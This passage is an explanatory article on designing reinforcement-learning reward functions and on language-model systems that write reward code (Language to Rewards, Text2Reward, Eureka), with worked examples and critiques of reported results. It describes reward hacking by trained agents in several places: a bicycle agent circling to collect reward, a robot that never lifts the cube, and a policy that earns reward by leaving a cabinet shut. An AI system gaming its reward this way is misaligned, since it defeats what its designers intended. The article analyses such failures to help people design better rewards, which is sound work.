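# Eureka, Text2Reward and related methods: reward functions written by language models

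## Reward functions and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and engineers have mostly written it by hand. Since 2023, systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward have used large language models to write it instead. The model writes the reward function as a short computer program, a simulated robot trains with it, and the model can then revise the program based on what the robot learned. A reward function may be only a dozen lines of code, but experts often get it wrong, even on toy problems.

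### An arm and a cube

In the Lift task from robosuite, a software library of simulated robot tasks, a robot arm has to pick up a cube from a table. The numbers in this example are the task's default settings.

At any moment, the *state* consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the gripper and the cube. The *agent*, the program in control, reads the state and picks an *action*, such as an acceleration for each joint. The simulator works out the next state, the reward function returns a number, and the cycle repeats, 20 times a second. One attempt is an *episode*. In Lift, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, after which the simulator puts everything back and the agent tries again. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network, and training adjusts that network.

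Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps (five seconds) counts for 37% of its value, and one that arrives after 500 steps counts for less than 1%. People who write reward functions tend to forget that rewards add up over time, which causes many of their mistakes.

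### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for lifting the cube is a positive number when the cube is off the table and zero otherwise. Lift uses this reward by default, with a value of 2.25 before any rescaling. A reward given only for success is called *sparse*. Sparse rewards are easy to write correctly but hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and random motion almost never closes a gripper around a cube and raises it. Nearly every early episode therefore ends with a total reward of zero, and the learning algorithm has no way to distinguish a near miss from a wild swing.

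A *dense* or *shaped* reward also gives credit for progress toward the goal. The function below uses the three terms in robosuite's shaped version of the reward. Its distance formula comes from *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, SAPIEN.

```
def reward(gripper_pos, cube_pos, holding, lifted):
    distance = norm(gripper_pos - cube_pos)   # in metres
    reach = 1 - tanh(10 * distance)           # between 0 and 1
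    grasp = 0.25 if holding else 0
    lift  = 1.0 if lifted else 0
    return reach + grasp + lift
```

| Situation | Reach | Grasp | Lift | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 30 cm from the cube | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Gripper 10 cm away | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripper 5 cm away | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Holding the cube on the table | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Holding the cube in the air | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

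Random motions now receive different rewards, so the algorithm can start learning long before the first successful lift. But this version requires choices that the sparse one did not, such as the 10 inside the distance formula. With a 10, an arm that starts half a metre away receives about 0.0001 for reaching, which gives it almost no guidance. A 2 would provide guidance from much further away, but closing the last five centimetres, where precision matters, would then add only 0.1.

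A small change to the task creates a worse problem. Suppose the episode ends as soon as the cube leaves the table, which is a natural way to set up a lifting exercise. An agent that lifts the cube at once collects 2.25, whereas an agent that grips the cube and keeps it on the table collects 1.25 at every step, for a discounted total of about 125 at γ = 0.99. The best policy under this reward is never to lift the cube. Lift itself doesn't have this problem because its episodes always run to full length, so an agent that holds the cube in the air keeps collecting 2.25 a step.

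*Reward hacking* is earning high reward in ways the designer did not intend. In a 1998 experiment on learning to ride a bicycle, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

### The reward and the goal are different things

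In both cases the designer had two quantities in mind but wrote down only the reward, which the agent trains on. The other is the *fitness score*, the result the designer cares about, such as the share of test episodes in which the cube ends up in the air.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the separation formal. They had animals in mind: evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal learns from hunger, thirst and curiosity, which are not the same thing. In their definition the best reward function for a given agent is the one that produces the highest expected fitness once the agent has learned from it, averaged over the environments it might meet. In compact form, the reward design problem is to choose the reward function R that maximises

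F(A(R))

Here A is the learning procedure and F is the fitness score. Working from the inside of the expression out, A trains on a candidate reward function R, and then F scores the result.

R might not need to differ from F for a learner with unlimited time. Singh and colleagues tested whether a different R helps a learner with a lifetime of 75,000 steps, in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry. Water earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The simplest, which rewarded only being fed, did very badly. The best penalized the agent by 0.05 per step when it was hungry and thirsty, but by only 0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included some penalty for thirst. The size of the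 penalty also mattered, because functions that made not being thirsty too attractive led the agent to drink enough but eat too little.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applies this definition to reward functions written as code, with F scoring the trained policy. It adds the condition that the designer can access F only by submitting a policy and getting back a number. The designer therefore can't compute a reward function's fitness from its code, and has to train a policy with each candidate to evaluate it.

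The formula also includes the learning procedure, so a reward function can be judged only together with the algorithm that learns from it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) returned to the food-and-water grid and trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under different settings. Over 1,000 repeated runs, agents trained on one of these functions earned an average total score between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8. Rankings of all the functions under different settings were almost unrelated (correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order). The formula also assumes a single learner. In a team, someone has to work out which member earned the reward, and each member's learning changes the task for the others.

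### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

There is one way to add hints to a reward without moving the target. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says roughly how promising each state s is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus earns the change in potential and loses it again if it moves back. Klassen (2016) illustrates this in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, using a toy bicycle on a row of positions. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and then back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the bicycle can accumulate reward forever by going back and forth. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row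 instead, the move back loses an extra 3, and the round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

The general argument is a matter of adding up. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and the later terms cancel in the same way. If the potential of the final state is zero, or the episode is long enough for discounting to make it negligible, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

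For the cube, one could use the reach and grasp terms as the potential and keep the lifting term as the real reward. Moving from 10 cm to 5 cm would then add about 0.29 to the reward, and moving back would subtract about 0.30. Holding the cube in the gripper without lifting it off the table, which earned 1.25 a step in the broken version, would now lose about 0.01 a step.

The theorem concerns only the best policy, which a neural network with a fixed amount of training may never get near. It also does not correct an underlying reward that is wrong. As Klassen points out, the ideal potential is the return that the best policy would collect from each state, and a designer who needs hints does not know those returns.

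Most reward functions in use lack this form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid that learns to run, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping without the guarantee. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, reports on a close reading of published reward functions for self-driving cars. None of the eight papers that used shaping used a recognised safe method. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays safely parked. Language models haven't changed the pattern much. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems that generate rewards, most of the resulting functions are weighted sums. Such a sum, like the cube function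 above, typically rewards being in a good position rather than getting into one, and the theorem does not cover it.

### How experts write rewards in practice

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, adjusting it after watching the results of training. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% consider their rewards suboptimal. That figure is hard to reconcile with a sample of 24, since 21 people would make 88% and 22 would make 92%. In the questionnaire's own tally, four respondents had seen no suboptimal behaviour after training, which leaves at most 20, or 83%. Either figure is a large majority, but the sample is small.

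In an experiment from the same paper, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on the food-and-water grid. The reward function had only four numbers to set, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Even so, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible by itself, but when the rewards are added up over an episode, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

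Most participants (83%) made the mistake of rating how good each state was in isolation, and only about 30% mentioned that the agent would accumulate these rewards. Nearly all of them shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn the task from the sparse reward. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and chose one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The participants were mostly graduate students working on a single toy problem, so the exact percentages may not apply to a robotics laboratory. But a real robot's reward function has many more than four numbers to set, and I see no reason to expect that to make it easier to write.

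With older methods, engineers don't have to write a reward function. The agent can learn from demonstrations of the task, or people can compare pairs of attempts and an algorithm can fit a reward to their preferences. Knox considers both methods easier to handle than a long-horizon reward, but argues that a well-formulated reward can take an agent far beyond what people can demonstrate or recognise as better.

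## Text2Reward: dense rewards from a task description

Text2Reward uses a language model to turn a task description, such as "Pick up cube A and place it on cube B", into a dense reward function written in Python. After training, a person describes what went wrong, and the model revises the code. The method came out in September 2023, three months after Language to Rewards, a Google DeepMind system that gave the language model much less freedom in defining the reward. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups both methods with Eureka.

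### Language to Rewards

People usually describe the result they want from a robot ("stand up"), but controlling its motors requires specifying a force at each joint, and language models are trained on little text about joint forces. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 specify a reward and used an optimiser to control the joints.

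GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes a motion. The template for a four-legged robot has lines for the height and tilt of the torso, the heading, the speed and the position of each foot, with blanks for numbers and lists of options. Given a second prompt, GPT-4 then turns the completed template into calls to a few functions that the researchers wrote beforehand. For the instruction "Turn on the faucet", one program defined the reward with only two calls. One rewards the robot for having its palm near the faucet handle, and the other rewards it for having the faucet fully open.

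The functions set the numbers in a formula whose form never changes:

R = −(w₁·n(r₁) + w₂·n(r₂) + …)

Each r is the gap between a current value and a target, such as the torso's height minus the desired height. The function n makes the gap positive, for example by squaring it, and w is a weight. The reward is therefore at most zero, which it reaches when every gap has closed. GPT-4 can choose the targets and switch terms off, but it can't invent a new term.

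Language to Rewards uses a planner, MuJoCo MPC, instead of training a policy. The planner uses a physics simulator to search for a short sequence of actions that earns a high reward. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner searches again from the new state. Because the motion appears immediately, a person can correct it in conversation. Yu and colleagues needed four instructions to get a simulated quadruped to stand up and moonwalk.

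The system solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, nine with the quadruped and eight with an arm and a dexterous hand. A system in which GPT-4 could only combine ready-made movements solved 50%. Without the template, GPT-4 often included a reward for an open drawer but left out one for moving the hand toward the handle, which gave the planner something close to a sparse reward.

The fixed formula is also the main limitation. Yu and colleagues note that each type of robot needs its own template and that the reward cannot change over time. The functions measure distances between named points, such as the palm and an apple, but a robot pushing a swivel chair, for example, can push it almost anywhere on its surface. The simulator for this task represents the chair as a *point cloud*, a large set of coordinates on that surface. The useful distance is from the gripper to the nearest of these points,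 which none of the listed functions computes. The robot also has to reach the chair, push it and then let it come to rest, but a fixed sum rewards all three stages at once.

### From a sentence to a trained policy

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, dropped the fixed formula and let GPT-4 write ordinary Python, including if-else statements and calculations on point clouds. GPT-4 still has to know what the simulator contains, so an expert describes the environment as a set of Python classes. In shortened form, part of the description for the cube tasks looks like this:

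```
class Robot:
    ee_pose            # position and orientation of the gripper
    qvel               # speed of each joint
    check_grasp(obj)   # True if the gripper holds obj

class RigidObject:
    pose               # position and orientation
    check_static()     # True if the object is at rest
```

The prompt also lists helper functions for distances and rotations, and it includes advice that gives GPT-4 some of an expert's knowledge of reward design. According to this advice, a typical reward combines the distance from gripper to object, the distance from object to goal and a penalty on the robot's actions, and rewarding a task in stages can make training more stable.

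The *zero-shot* prompt contains nothing more. The *few-shot* version adds a single worked example. A search program compares the new instruction with those in a library of tasks and retrieves the reward code for the closest match. Xie and colleagues excluded the expert code for the task itself.

The system then runs the code and sends any error message back to GPT-4 for repair until it runs without errors. According to Xie and colleagues, this cuts the error rate from 10% to near zero. They also checked 200 unrepaired functions by hand and found errors in 13% of the zero-shot ones and 10% of the few-shot ones. The most common mistake was using an attribute from a different class. Running the code catches crashes, but it doesn't detect functions that reward the wrong behaviour.

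Text2Reward then trains a policy with PPO or SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A training run took between half an hour and ten hours, depending on the task. Without seeing the code, a person then watches videos of the robot, looks at the learning curve, and writes down what happened and what should improve. GPT-4 receives these comments with its previous code and writes a new version, which needs another training run.

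### Two rewards for lifting a cube

Xie and colleagues print several generated functions in their appendix, including two for raising a cube by 20 cm. Simplified, the zero-shot function is a sum:

```
reward = -0.4 * gripper_to_cube
reward += 0.2 if holding else 0
reward -= 0.4 * abs(cube_height - 0.2)
if cube_height >= 0.2:
    reward += 0.1 * (cube_height - 0.2)
```

The few-shot function works in stages:

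```
if height_gained >= 0.2 and arm_is_still:
    return 5
reward = 1 - tanh(5 * gripper_to_cube)
if holding:
    reward += 1
    reward += 1 - tanh(5 * abs(0.2 - height_gained))
```

The table shows what each function returns per step. The values leave out the zero-shot function's small penalty on actions and are calculated as if a gripper holding the cube were at the cube's centre.

| Situation | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
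|---|---|---|
| Gripper 30 cm from the cube | −0.192 | 0.09 |
| Gripper 5 cm away | −0.092 | 0.76 |
| Holding the cube on the table | 0.128 | 2.24 |
| Cube raised by 18 cm | 0.200 | 2.90 |
| Cube raised by 20 cm, arm still | 0.194 | 5 |

The best policy under the zero-shot reward holds the cube 2 cm below the height that counts as success, because the code compares the height of the cube's centre with 20 cm, and the centre starts 2 cm above the table. In a comment, GPT-4 described the last term as a reward for keeping the cube at the goal height, but the term is zero at that height, and above it the penalty in the previous term is four times as large as this reward. Xie and colleagues attribute the weaker results of zero-shot code on this task to the way it adds the stages together. The 2 cm error may also have contributed.

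The few-shot function gives clearly more reward for each stage than for the one before. Like the robosuite reward, it depends on the episode continuing after success.

GPT-4 seems to have taken weights as well as structure from the worked example. Its reward for Lift Cube gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, as does the expert reward for a neighbouring task, Pick Cube, and the two share some variable names. Its reward for Pick Cube likewise uses the values 2.25 and 0.25 from the expert reward for Lift Cube. This generated reward trained better policies than the expert reward for Pick Cube, and Xie and colleagues conclude that language models can tune a reward's weights. The listings suggest a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 copied the weights from the example and they happened to work well.

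### Results

The main test used 17 simulated robot manipulation tasks, ten from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill2. Each task comes with a *reference reward*, a hand-written function that its developers supply. Xie and colleagues trained policies on the generated rewards and on the reference rewards, then compared success rates and learning speed over five random seeds. The generated rewards did about as well as the reference rewards or better on 13 tasks, and they were better in at least one respect on four of the 17. The paper gives no numerical threshold for "about as well". However, the researchers chose the training settings that suited the reference rewards best and kept them for the generated ones. This gave the reference rewards an advantage, since changing the settings can change how reward functions rank.

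A version of the Language to Rewards prompt worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks. This is weak evidence against the original system, because Xie and colleagues replaced its planner with reinforcement learning. In a more informative test, they removed every if-else statement from the experts' reward functions, which left a plain sum of terms. These sums did about as well as zero-shot code on three easier tasks but failed on three harder ones. So for the harder tasks, choosing sensible terms was not enough, even when experts had chosen them.

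The swivel chair fits this pattern, since the robot failed with zero-shot code but pushed the chair reliably with few-shot code. GPT-4 had help here too, as several lines of its function match the expert's almost exactly, including the speed limits below which the chair counts as stationary. GPT-4 did not have access to the expert code for this task, so the lines presumably came from a similar task by the same developers.

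Reward code that looked better did not always produce better results. One zero-shot function for opening a cabinet door gives 1.0 point per step whenever the handle is still, which the robot can earn by leaving the door shut. Yet Xie and colleagues report that zero-shot code beat few-shot code on this task. The few-shot function looks more careful, but the robot learned more slowly with it, which they attribute to a missing reward for moving the door.

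For six locomotion tasks without a reference reward, the researchers watched videos of 100 attempts each and agreed on which ones had succeeded:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant (four legs) | Move forward | 94% |
| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95% |

These rates are high, but the judges had built the system, and the paper mentions no independent or blind check. The back flip shows why such a check would help. Its code rewards the speed of the foot joint in either direction, so it does not distinguish a back flip from a front flip, though the robot may well have flipped backwards every time.

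Xie and colleagues also moved two policies, one for picking up cubes and one for stacking them, from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm. A depth camera and an image segmentation model estimated where the cubes were. Photographs and videos show the arm completing both tasks, but the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate, so it is unclear how often the transfer works.

### What feedback can fix

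Feedback helped most clearly in the stacking task. After the first round of training, the robot placed cube A on cube B but did not let go. The first draft of the reward function explains this fairly well. Holding the cube in place earned about 3 points per step, while letting go earned 5 if the cube stayed still but at most 1 if it moved or fell.

The first comment to GPT-4 was that the robot should release the cube. The new code added 5 points for doing so and a term worth plus or minus 3, depending on whether the gripper had let go. The robot then succeeded some of the time. After a second comment, GPT-4 added more terms, including one for how far the gripper had opened. When GPT-4 wrote the first drafts from few-shot prompts, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

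This result comes from one task and three generated functions per version. It also depended on the first draft, because feedback improved the zero-shot functions much less. Xie and colleagues argue that people without programming or reinforcement learning experience could give the feedback, but they gave it themselves. Their second comment was "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably", and a newcomer who saw a robot sometimes drop a cube would not ask for a denser reward. A comment on the Ant is a better example of ordinary feedback. The instruction to lie down had not specified which way up, and one sentence about the torso was enough to correct it.

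In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues later compared Text2Reward with their own system, also called ROSETTA, using participants hired online. The participants watched a robot and asked for changes in their own words, sometimes changing the goal, and each method had one attempt to respond. Participants were more satisfied with ROSETTA for every kind of request except corrections of a mistake. Text2Reward was designed for corrections over several rounds, so the test was harder than its intended use, but the results suggest that it works less well when people change their minds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later re-implemented methods of this kind to compare them under equal conditions.

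### How much expert work remains

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) reports that ManiSkill's developers spent more than a month on the reward for opening cabinet doors, which has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers. Text2Reward replaces this effort with a prompt and a few hours of training, at least for tasks where the zero-shot version works. The few-shot version still depends on some of this expert effort, because its examples come from a library that experts had to start.

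DrS trains a classifier for each stage of a task to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that didn't, and uses the classifiers as a dense reward for new objects. The DrS paper contrasts this with Text2Reward, which it says needs the task's source code and a pool of example rewards. It presents these requirements as differences in assumptions between two concurrent papers, but they also fairly qualify Text2Reward's claim to be "data-free".

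The point about examples applies only to the few-shot version, but the one about source code applies to both, although GPT-4 gets an expert's summary instead of the code itself. The expert has to know the simulator well enough to decide which quantities belong in that summary, and GPT-4 can't properly use any that are left out. DrS has requirements too, namely related tasks to train on and a test for each stage. Its test for grasping a door handle calls the same kind of ManiSkill2 function that appears in Text2Reward's class description. Mu and colleagues also used 100 to 200 demonstrations for each family of tasks in their experiments.

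Both methods also assume that the reward function can look up where everything is. A simulator provides this information directly, but for the real arm it had to come from a camera.

Later systems have automated some of the expert's work. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language model extracts the lists of states and actions from a description of the system, and another model then writes the reward. Someone still has to supply the description. Eureka, released a month after Text2Reward, gives the language model the environment's source code.

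## Eureka: searching over reward code

Eureka replaces Text2Reward's human critic with a search. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions for a task, a simulated robot trains with each one, and the program keeps the function whose policy gets the highest fitness score. GPT-4 then receives that function with a log of its training run and writes 16 revisions. Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA and three American universities posted the paper on 19 October 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They call the result human-level reward design because Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

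### The algorithm

In simplified form, one search looks like this:

```
best_code, best_score = None, -infinity
feedback = None

for round in range(5):
    candidates = [gpt4(task, environment_code, feedback) for i in range(16)]
    policies   = [train_with_ppo(code) for code in candidates]
    scores     = [F(policy) for policy in policies]

    winner   = position of the highest score
    feedback = candidates[winner] + training log of the winner
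    if scores[winner] > best_score:
        best_code, best_score = candidates[winner], scores[winner]
```

The `task` is a short description, such as "To make the ant run forward as fast as possible". The `environment_code` is the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the robot observes. A script extracts it, leaving out any existing reward. This excerpt replaces the summary that an expert had to write for Text2Reward. It gives GPT-4 the names of the available variables and shows how the simulator calculates them. Using only an excerpt also keeps the prompt short enough for GPT-4.

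The rest of the prompt is the same for every task and contains no example rewards. It tells GPT-4 to use only variables from the environment and to return the total reward and a list of its components. It also suggests transforming a component with a function such as an exponential to keep it in a fixed range. Each such function needs its own adjustable constant, called a temperature in the prompt.

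GPT-4 writes the 16 candidates independently. Text2Reward sends error messages back to GPT-4 for repair, whereas Eureka samples enough candidates that at least one is likely to run. If each candidate had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is about 1 in 65,000. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

However, the 16 drafts in a batch sometimes repeat the same idea. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examines a batch that Eureka produced for the ant and finds candidates that differ only in wording. Two of the functions do the same thing but name their main term differently, `forward_velocity_reward` in one and `velocity_reward` in the other.

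Eureka trains one policy with PPO on each candidate reward that executes without error, then scores the policy with F. A score from a single run is noisy because the same reward can produce a good policy with one random seed and a poor one with another.

Eureka sends only the winner of each round back to GPT-4. It discards the other 15 candidates, their logs and everything from earlier rounds, so GPT-4 gets no record of what has already failed. The last two lines of the loop store the best function so far. The next round starts from the latest winner even if an earlier one scored higher, so scores can fall for a while.

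Each search ran for five rounds of 16 candidates, or 80 in total. Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times for each environment, for up to 400 training runs, and took the best of the five outcomes. They then trained five new policies with the final reward function and averaged their scores.

### Three kinds of edit

To show how rewards change during a search, Ma and colleagues print one for the Shadow Hand, a simulated five-fingered hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version, in shortened form, is:

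```
rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
rotation = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
distance = min(norm(fingertips - object_pos))
reward   = rotation + distance
```

After several edits it becomes:

```
rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)
distance = exp(-10 * min(norm(fingertips - object_pos)))
too_fast = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
reward   = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * too_fast
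```

The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers. When the object's numbers match the target's, `dot` returns 1, `rot_diff` is 0 and the rotation reward is 1.

One edit changes a constant, from 20 to 30. This makes the reward fall off faster as the object turns away from the target:

| Angle from the target | Rotation reward with 20 | Rotation reward with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 6° (about the limit for success) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
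| 30° | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 90° | 0.05 | 0.01 |

As with the choice between 2 and 10 in the cube example, the larger number gives more precision near the target and less guidance far from it.

Another edit changes the form of the distance term. The first version added the distance itself to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away from the object. The new version is close to 1 when a fingertip touches the object and falls towards 0 as the hand moves away.

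The last edit adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast and gives each of the three terms a weight. It also contains a new mistake, because the penalty is largest just above the speed limit of 0.5 and shrinks as the object spins faster. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and less than 0.01 at 1.5. A hand that already breaks the limit can therefore reduce the penalty by spinning the object even faster.

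Eureka doesn't check whether a reward term does what its name suggests. It keeps whichever of the 16 reward functions trains the highest-scoring policy, so it can keep a flawed function and discard a correct one.

### Reward reflection

GPT-4 can see from the fitness score how well a policy did, but not which part of the reward to change. Eureka therefore adds a text summary called *reward reflection*. It lists the value of each reward component and of the fitness score at about ten points during training, along with the highest, lowest and average values. The prompt asks for the components separately so that the summary can include them.

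GPT-4 also gets three rules for reading the numbers:

1. If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole function.
2. If a component hardly changes during training, the learning algorithm can't improve it in its present form. Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or remove it.
3. If one component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The prompt has no reward templates, but it does contain some human knowledge about how to debug a reward function, in the form of advice that an experienced engineer might give.

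The paper's appendix includes several logs with GPT-4's replies. In one, a humanoid robot has to run as fast as possible, and its reward has a speed component and an upright posture component. During training, the speed component rose from 1 to 204, while the posture component stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 had followed the suggestion to use exponentials, but an exponential stays within a fixed range only if its input does, and the robot kept getting faster. In the next version, GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which would reduce a value of 204 to about 3. It also added a penalty for energy use. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. GPT-4 also divided the torso height by 10, which made little sense because the posture component was already nearly constant and this made it vary even less.

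A second log, from the Shadow Hand, is less convincing. The reward had only the rotation term, and the fitness score counted how many targets in a row the hand reached:

```
rotation_reward:   0.03  0.31  0.30  0.32  0.34  ...
targets in a row:  0.00  0.83  1.85  2.89  3.72  ...  8.83
```

GPT-4 rated the rotation term mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5. The best score rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and Ma and colleagues include this among their examples of targeted editing. But this penalty, like the one above, shrinks as the speed rises. It is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at 6, so the new reward differs from the old one only in a narrow band of speeds. Each score comes from one training run, and the second is the best of a new batch of 16, so the 12% gain could be luck.

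### Results on 29 tasks

Nine of the tasks come with Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's robot simulator. They include balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a quadcopter hovering, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, and making an ant or a humanoid run. The other 20 come from a benchmark in which a pair of Shadow Hands performs tasks such as throwing and catching objects, opening a bottle or pouring from a kettle. One policy controls both hands, although each hand could be a separate agent. The 29 tasks cover ten types of robot.

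Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with three alternatives:

- **Human** is the task's reference reward.
- **Sparse** uses the fitness score itself as the reward.
- **L2R** is their own version of Language to Rewards, with a new template and set of functions for these robots. They based the functions on the terms of the human rewards where they could, which gave L2R some help.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The abstract says Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, so the figure apparently counts ties as wins. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing the pole, but much worse on complicated ones. It also did worse than Eureka's first round alone, when both methods had tried 16 candidates.

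The second headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. The tasks measure different things, such as speed, distance and success rate, so Ma and colleagues put them on a common scale with a *human-normalised score*:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Suppose a robot reaches a speed of 2 when trained on the sparse reward, 6 on the human reward and 8 on Eureka's. Eureka's score is then (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5, which means its gain over the sparse reward is 50% larger than the human reward's. A score of 0 means no better than the sparse reward, and a score of 1 means as good as the human reward, provided the human reward beat the sparse one.

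When the human reward is hardly better than the sparse one, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become very large. One of Eureka's rewards for opening the cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging all 29. The upper limit stops a single task from dominating the average. The lower limit favours Eureka, because its score on a task where it did worse than the sparse reward counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

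Even with the limits, the average is a poor guide to the improvement on a typical task. If Eureka had scored the maximum of 3 on eight tasks and only matched the human reward on the other 21, the average improvement would be 55%.

Eureka's results do not depend entirely on Isaac Gym. In one test in another simulator, MuJoCo, a humanoid ran at a speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one. MuJoCo's observation code looks quite different, with hundreds of numbers in one long list and a comment explaining each one, but GPT-4 could work with it after a change to only one formatting tip in the prompt.

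### Which parts of the method matter

Ma and colleagues removed parts of Eureka to see how much each contributes.

The Eureka paper tests iteration by having GPT-4 write 32 first drafts and no revisions. The best of these did worse than two rounds of Eureka, which also produce 32 candidates. More first drafts therefore did not replace iteration, at least with 32 candidates. The paper does not make this comparison for the full 80. On average, Eureka's first-round rewards were worse than the human ones and overtook them only after revision.

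Without reward reflection, GPT-4 saw only how the fitness score changed during training, and the average human-normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger for more complicated robots. This figure is an average over restarts, whereas the main results use the best restart. Reflection therefore improves a typical search, but its effect on the best of five searches could be smaller.

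Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but the rewards still matched or beat the human-written ones on most Isaac Gym tasks. The search can evidently make up for some of a model's weaknesses, since it needs only one good candidate in each round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later tested many such design choices on equal budgets.

### How different the rewards are from human ones

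GPT-4 might have seen similar reward functions in training and repeated them. Both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends, but researchers had used tasks like the ant and the humanoid for years before that.

Ma and colleagues recorded every step a policy took while training on a Eureka reward, calculated the reward that the human-written function would have given at each step, and measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, although the Eureka rewards in those cases produced better policies than the human ones. Ma and colleagues argue that in these cases Eureka discovered principles of reward design that may run counter to human intuition.

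The low correlations are good evidence against copying. The negative correlations are harder to interpret, and the code in the two printed examples suggests more ordinary explanations for them.

One of them is the cabinet reward that scored 11.98, with a correlation of −0.30. It includes the term exp(20 × opening), where the opening is how far the drawer has moved. This term is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, where the task counts as solved. Each of the two terms for reaching the handle is at most 1. An expert might hesitate to let one term outweigh the rest by so much, but it concentrates the reward on opening the drawer, which is the designer's goal.

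The other example, for the Shadow Hand, has a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45. Its rotation term looks like a mistake:

```
q_dist   = dot(object_rot, goal_rot)
q_dist   = min(q_dist, 1 - q_dist)
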